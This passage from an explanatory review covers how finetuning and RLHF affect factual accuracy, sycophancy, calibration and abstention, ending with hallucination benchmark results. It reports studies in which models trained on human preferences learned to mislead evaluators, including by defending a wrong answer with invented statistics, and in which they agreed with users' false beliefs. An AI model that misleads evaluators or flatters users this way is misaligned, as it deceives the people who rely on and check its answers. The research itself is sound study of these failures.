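| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
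| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims in the training answers from 50% to 100% cut the number of unsupported claims from roughly 6,500 to 2,500, but it also cut supported claims by more than a third. Much of the improvement came from refusing to write about obscure people. These refusals fit the blind-guess hypothesis, because once the unknown claims were gone, refusals were the main response that the training data still paired with unfamiliar subjects. Unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown facts, since the bottom two rows are almost the same. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the training answers with more known claims were longer.

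Ordinary instruction tuning may harm a model's recall of known facts less than the controlled experiments suggest. When Kaplan and colleagues finetuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

Developers have begun to act on these findings. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took care to align Llama 3's instruction data with what the model had learned in pretraining. Among the methods researchers have proposed, FLAME changes the data by training on a model's own answers, and *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the loss.

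### Can finetuning simply teach the missing facts?

A model that learns a fact from a demonstration is no longer guessing when it states that fact. Finetuning can teach a model the facts needed for its training questions, but using those facts in other questions is harder. In one test of models finetuned on specialised material, *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to the training data and 0% recall for newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

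Varied training data helps a model use facts in a different format. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with fictional capitals, the model still could not complete a list entry after training four times as long on plain statements. First training it on facts about currencies, phrased in two ways, raised its score on the new capitals in list form to 90%.

The damage to old facts is also mostly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through known facts, then added a penalty in later training when the model's predictions moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

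Goldberg was therefore too pessimistic about supervised training, at least when developers can test what the base model knows. Adding facts still doesn't teach a model how to respond to questions it can't answer. Schulman proposed including demonstrations of uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. But he acknowledged that RLHF depended on human approval, which favours "what's convincing, what sounds right."

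## Do people's preferences reward true answers?

People's preferences only partly reward true answers. Raters tend to choose the true answer when they can recognise it, but they also favour answers that are confident, long or agree with the user, and RLHF magnifies whatever they favour. So Schulman's worry that approval depends on "what sounds right" is well founded, although the best-known experiment on the subject had serious flaws. Sycophancy is the clearest example of the problem, but tuned models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually stick to a true answer under pressure better than their base versions do.

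### How training magnifies a preference

The objective used for InstructGPT has an exact solution if we leave out the pretraining term (by setting $\gamma$ to zero) and assume that training finds the best possible model. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ after supervised finetuning and $r(y)$ its reward. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

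The solution turns out to be

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the definition of $\pi^\star$ to get $r(y)=\beta\log\left(\pi^\star(y)/\pi_0(y)\right)+\beta\log Z$, and substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^\star(y)}$$

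The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^\star$, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. So $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^\star$. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

Suppose that after supervised finetuning a model answers the coughing question truthfully 60% of the time and repeats the myth 40% of the time. Raters like the way the myth is written and choose it in about 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the true answer keeps its weight of 0.6, while the myth's weight grows to $0.4\times e\approx 1.09$. The true answer's probability therefore falls to $0.6/1.69$, or about 36%. If raters favoured the true answer by the same margin, its probability would rise to about 80%.

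A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect much stronger. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a false answer needs a reward advantage of only $0.02\times\log 1.5$, or about 0.008, to become as likely as a true one that started at 60%. Raters would only have to choose the false answer 50.2% of the time to produce that advantage. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so such a small preference is unlikely to have its full effect. But a slight lean in one direction persists over thousands of comparisons, while random disagreements between raters tend to cancel out.

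The formula has no term for truth. If raters like both answers equally, the true one stays at 60%. An answer that starts at zero stays there, so this kind of preference training can't supply a fact that the model would never have written.

### Who judged InstructGPT's answers?

A true answer earns a higher reward only if the rater recognises that it is true. Ouyang and colleagues chose labellers who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings agreed with the researchers' own, but did not test their knowledge of particular subjects. Seventeen of the 19 labellers who answered a survey had a university degree. The researchers generally told labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. To save money, they had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so nobody else would have caught that person's factual mistakes.

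Skipping keeps some uninformed guesses out of the data. It also leaves fewer comparisons on difficult subjects, so the reward model must extrapolate from easier ones. That reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored answers from the 175-billion-parameter model, because larger reward models were unstable in training. A reward model that hasn't learned a fact can judge an answer only by how it is written, which may be why Kang and colleagues' reward model overrated unfamiliar claims.

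Labellers put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluation. Even then, the instructions allowed them to rate a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice.

InstructGPT tends to hedge too much, as in its reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility, and they suspect that this led the reward model to give hedged answers higher scores.

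The other habit is accepting false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, including one from "some experts" that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of this, but still left each person to decide why eating socks mattered to them. GPT-3 had also accepted the premise, with a reply about tasting enlightenment, so human feedback did not create the problem, though it made the false answer sound more responsible. The researchers thought the model had little chance to learn to reject false premises because few training prompts contained them. They also thought that asking labellers to look for such failures could greatly reduce both habits.

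### Confidence and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors affect raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

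The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write in different tones. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
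| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders. Crowdworkers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, while the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. The researchers' subset had only 300 responses across five styles, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. But the crowdworkers missed most of the errors, which is harder to dismiss. Assertive responses also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

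The cautious responses were probably more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters in the same experiments preferred longer responses, up to the point where they became repetitive, and that preference would then work against accuracy. Hosking and colleagues also cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who studied answers to programming questions. People in that study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

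Hosking and colleagues offer only tentative evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

A more direct test is to train a model on human preferences and see whether people become worse at judging its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with either a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments or a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. In the second, another model wrote programs and was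 rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests.

Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their work more often. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted wrong output, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
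|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written by the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort.

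In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found problems that the paper doesn't mention. On the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't check an argument against it. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. When they reran the original setup, the model learned to answer with the same letter almost every time.

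They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, the model in training learned little beyond guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the passage. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or fix the other two setups, including the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the prompts.

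Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators often can't check everything. Some rating work is like that, but this design makes the result much narrower. When a reward model can't tell which answer is true, an answer gets no reward for being true, and in the formula above only persuasiveness changes its probability. When the evidence is available, the same kind of training can make a model more accurate. A labeller who checks a summary against a short article has much of that evidence, but one who judges an obscure fact from memory does not.

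### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a version of this problem in which the pleasing answer depends on who is asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA fell by up to 27%. Llama 2's accuracy fell the most and GPT-4's the least. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users credited famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

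To test whether human preferences were the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then fitted a model that used those labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

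The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception, and the reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed and truthful answers that didn't. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Training with a reward model like this rewards a language model both for correcting people and for being convincing when it does.

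The effect on the finished model was mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy, giving biased feedback and repeating the user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers, repeating the user's mistakes and changing an answer to suit the user both became less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so some of it must come from earlier stages. Results from Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model, also suggest this. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that, at every model size, it abandoned answers it otherwise got almost perfectly right when the prompt combined a claim to authority with a false belief.

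More recent work questions how strongly people prefer to hear agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets: the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

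| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual claims, people liked agreement most when the user was right. Worryingly, though, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed unsound moral or personal claims. Even a sensible preference for agreeing with correct users can mislead a model. If most users in the data are right, the model may learn that agreement earns reward and keep agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these datasets, so they can't say how often that happens.

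They also found a source of sycophancy outside training. Putting a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

### Does tuning make models sycophantic?

None of this shows that a tuned model is more sycophantic than its base model, because most of these experiments tested only tuned models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families went along with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, but that rate would have to be compared with the rate for base models to show an effect of tuning.

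De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide one. They tested 56 open models from six families, with between 0.3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each question had a true answer $a$ and a plausible false one $b$. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly at least once in 20 free attempts and on which it favoured the true option, so a change of answer meant giving up something the model knew. They measured a model's preference for the truth as

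$$S=\log P(a)-\log P(b)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives each option. Call this margin $S_0$ without pressure and $S_t$ under a type of pressure $t$. The effect of the pressure is $\Delta S_t=S_t-S_0$, and the model flips to the false answer when

$$-\Delta S_t>S_0$$

A model can resist pressure either because it starts with a stronger preference for the true answer or because the pressure moves it less. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 95% and the false one 5%, its log-odds margin is 2.9. Pressure that reduces the margin by 2 leaves the true answer ahead, at 72%. If the model had started at 80%, a margin of 1.4, the same pressure would have put the false answer ahead.

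Across all the models, 55% of answers flipped when an expert endorsed the false answer, 46% when a random person did and 21% when a majority did. When the user believed the false answer, 17% flipped if the user was very unsure and 47% if the user was very sure. Offering money for the false answer flipped 33%. Saying that the user was a child or a professor, without endorsing an answer, flipped fewer than 1%.

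The researchers then compared 23 tuned models with their base versions, taking each model's flip rate under the type of pressure that affected it most. They use "instruction-tuned" for models that have been through all of a developer's post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Above 7 billion parameters, tuning helped fairly reliably. Below that, results were mixed, but the losses tended to be much larger than the gains, with a median loss of 42 percentage points and a median gain of 9. Small tuned models aren't always worse, since Pandere and colleagues' tuned models, with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters, followed short false claims much less often than their base versions did.

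On identical questions, averaged over the types of pressure that endorsed a false answer, tuning cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. To explain the difference, De Marez and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$S_t^{\mathrm{tuned}}-S_t^{\mathrm{base}}=\left(S_0^{\mathrm{tuned}}-S_0^{\mathrm{base}}\right)+\left(\Delta S_t^{\mathrm{tuned}}-\Delta S_t^{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

The first part is the change in how strongly the model favors the true answer before any pressure, and its median was +10.75. The second is the change in how far pressure moves the model, and its median was −2.67, meaning that pressure moved tuned models further. However, tuned models have more extreme probabilities in general. After adjusting for that, tuning still greatly increased how strongly models favored the true answer, but its effect on how far pressure moved them was indistinguishable from zero.

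This also helps explain why size matters. In small models, tuning strengthened the preference for the truth only modestly and tended to make the models easier to sway with pressure. As tuned models got larger, their preference for the truth grew faster than it did in base models, and pressure swayed them less. In simulations without these two differences between tuned and base models, about 80% of the dependence on size disappeared.

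The paired comparison uses only 87 distinct questions with two options each, and the 7-point average benefit is not statistically secure if we treat the 23 model pairs as the sample. The comparison also leaves out questions the model can't answer, where it has no preference for the truth to protect it. Still, base models give in to false claims too, and for larger models tuning usually helps on facts they know, so the claim that tuning makes models sycophantic is too simple. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could also make it easier to talk out of a true answer.

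### Would better-informed raters help?

One response is that raters misjudge answers because of their circumstances, so developers should give them more time, knowledge or help. The experiments above offer some support for this. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy rose once the reward model had the passage. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

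Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between truthful and sycophantic answers. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions in question. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since the sycophantic answers did not flatter these raters' own beliefs, this suggests that ignorance is part of the problem. Collecting more ratings from equally uninformed people would probably help little with the hardest questions.

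To estimate how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy, the researchers told a model to write 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception and had different judges pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model picked was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the ideal judge did.

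Better tools may not be enough if raters don't use them well. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who could look facts up still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. They suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several raters' judgements. How developers ask for a preference may also matter, since the annotators for Community Alignment showed almost no overall lean towards agreement. But those annotators also saw different conversations, so the procedure may not be the reason.

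Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that followed instructions either for or against each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions favoured the values and 36.9% when they opposed them. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, favouring them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

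The reward model also needs the knowledge that experts use to judge answers. Wen and colleagues fitted one of their reward models to the judgements of people who had no time limit, but it still rewarded bad arguments because it wasn't given the passage. An expert labeller can pick the right date for an obscure event, but a reward model without that information may learn only that experts prefer precise dates. Developers can avoid relying on taste by checking the facts in each answer and using the results to choose between them. Even with an ideal judge, though, Sharma and colleagues still got sycophantic answers to a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the 4,096 attempts was truthful.

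## Do tuned models know when they do not know?

Tuned models can partly tell when they do not know an answer. Their token probabilities still help to separate right answers from wrong ones, but post-training tends to push these probabilities too high, and the confidence the models state in words is often too high as well. Whether a model abstains when it is unsure also depends partly on what its developer rewarded. In late 2026, when one leading Google model does not answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and abstains in nearly all other cases. One of OpenAI's models gives a wrong answer in 59% of such cases.

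### How to read a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points below the line mean that it is overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

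| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

The usual summary of such a curve is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the size of each group. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, write it as

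$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b)-\mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

where $S_b$ is one of $B$ groups, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are a group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example it is $0.5\times15+0.3\times15+0.2\times5=13$ points.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to an answer or by asking it how sure it is. When asked for the year of a battle, a model may give the year it ranks most likely a token probability of 60% but write that it is 90% sure. The stated figure is just more generated text and need not match the token probability. Whether the model answers at all depends on a cut-off. At 60%, a model trained to answer whenever it is more than half sure will give the year, while one with a cut-off of 70% will abstain. A model can therefore have well-calibrated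 token probabilities and still answer every question, however unsure it is.

Token probabilities are also hard to use with free-text answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Most calibration curves therefore come from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known calibration curves are in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report compares the probabilities the model gave to answers A to D with how often those answers were right, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, or less than one percentage point. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

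Pretraining favours calibration because its loss penalizes a model for being too sure. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 90% in a type of sentence where it is right only 70% of the time, and another continuation gets the remaining 10%. The average loss is

$$-0.7\log 0.9-0.3\log 0.1\approx 0.76$$

Changing the probabilities to 70% and 30% would cut the loss to 0.61, which is the lowest it can go.

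Reinforcement learning has no such term. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, the answer to a question is A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance, and that it earns one point for a right answer. If it picks A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

This is highest when $q=1$, so training pushes the model towards picking A every time. A model that always picks A is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it picks A only 70% of the time. But it also gives A a token probability of 100%, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. The reward in this example always matches the truth, so RLHF can spoil token probabilities even without flawed human judgement, which can make calibration worse. The KL penalty only limits how far the probabilities move.

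In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. A model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed that. Temperature divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant, and the results are then converted back into probabilities that sum to 1. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. It can't change which option the model ranks first, so RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the model's confidence, which still tracked how likely the model was to be right.

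The same researchers had models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates were better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though the predictions were less well calibrated there. These experiments mostly used models without RLHF, so they are better evidence about the information in a base model than about a chatbot's answers to users.

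### Asking a model how sure it is

Developers of commercial chatbots often hide token probabilities, but users can still prompt a model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, with questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and a science test. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. Prompting a model to consider several possible answers before stating its confidence also improved calibration.

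That advice doesn't seem to hold for smaller models. Proskurina and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of easy school science questions and a test of common sense. They call the tuned versions instruction-tuned, which here means the versions that developers released after post-training. Besides calibration, they measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the $M$ options of a question, using normalized entropy:

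$$H=-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. $H$ is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. These are the results on MMLU, with the base model's figure first in each cell:

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Stated confidence | ECE, probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 59.8% → 68.7% | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
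| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 84.9% → 91.5% | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.608 → 0.457 | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

The change in Qwen's entropy is comparable to raising the probability of the top answer among four options from 85% to 97%, with the remainder split evenly among the other three. That lowers entropy from about 0.42 to about 0.12. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with this increase in confidence.

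Tuning raised both kinds of confidence and worsened the calibration of the probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test. Accuracy rose clearly in four, fell clearly in one and hardly moved in the others. The biggest gain in accuracy was Mistral's on the common-sense test, from 57.4% to 69.2%, but its stated confidence there rose from 47.9% to 92.2%.

Results for stated confidence were more mixed. Its calibration improved in six of the nine cases, partly because some base models' stated confidence had been far too low. Llama's base version was right on 82% of the science questions, but its stated confidence was 49% on average. After tuning, its accuracy was the same and its stated confidence was 90%, much closer to its accuracy. However, the tuned Llama's stated confidence was also 91% or 92% on the other two tests, where it was right 68% and 76% of the time. Tuned Mistral's stated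 confidence stayed between 91% and 94% on all three tests, while its accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%. Stated confidence that barely changes when the questions get harder is of little use to someone deciding which answers to check. Tuned Qwen's stated confidence was lowest on the test where it was most accurate.

In eight of the nine cases, the tuned model's stated confidence was also less well calibrated than its probabilities, and in the ninth they tied. Tian and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they tested much larger models on questions without listed options.

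Another way to detect a model's uncertainty is to sample an explanation several times and look for disagreement. Tuning may make this method less effective too. Proskurina and colleagues had each model explain its answer five times, and in every case the explanations were more alike after tuning.

### Do larger, tuned models stop avoiding questions?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked at models' behaviour instead of probabilities. They compared GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting data, and classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

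Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but got many of the newly attempted ones wrong. For several tuned models, wrong answers made up more than 60% of all responses that weren't correct, a measure close to what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

The researchers also had people judge how difficult the questions were. Models did better on questions that people found easy but still made mistakes on them, so users couldn't find a range of simple questions where they could safely rely on the answers. People who checked the models' answers accepted wrong ones as right roughly 10% to 40% of the time.

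The finding about avoidance is weaker than it looks, because the avoidant category includes irrelevant responses as well as ones that admit ignorance. Base models often give irrelevant responses. GPT-3, for example, answered a request for a story with more requests for stories. Suppose a base model is asked 100 questions and gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong, and produces irrelevant text for the other 50. After tuning, it attempts all 100 and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. It is right on 60% of its attempts both times, but wrong answers rise from 29% to 100% of the responses that weren't correct. The model's awareness of its own ignorance hasn't changed, since it never admitted ignorance before tuning.

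The change still matters for users, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognize as useless than irrelevant text. But the study is poor evidence that tuning destroyed an ability to abstain. Its newest models date from 2023, and its addition and anagram tasks don't test factual recall.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues proved that base models must make some errors. They argue that these errors survive post-training because of how developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever $q$ is above zero, even for a random guess at a birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

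Now suppose that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives

$$q(1-t)-(1-q)t>0$$

The two $qt$ terms cancel, leaving $q>t$. So a model gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

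Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each test's instructions. This makes clear how cautious the model should be, and lets researchers check whether it abstains more when they raise the threshold. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nearly all gave no credit for abstaining. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

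The rule works well only if the model's estimate of $q$ separates its good answers from its bad ones. Yona and colleagues call this ability discrimination.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six subject areas: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write the questions from authoritative sources and discard those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

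Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Each wrong answer subtracts 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was right slightly less often, at 36%, but it guessed much less often, so it led the index with a score of 4.8.

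Jackson and colleagues found that models from three companies led in different subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers normalized the scores within each subject, so the results are useful for choosing a model for a particular field but not for judging which field is hardest.

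In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones and corrects ambiguous or mistaken ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once. Models score about 2 points lower on it on average, so the best scores have improved enormously since 2025. These are the results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong answers follow from the other columns, as does the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5:

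| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis reported in November that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been right at least about as often as Opus 5.5. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it therefore answered no more than about 21 of every 100 questions wrongly.

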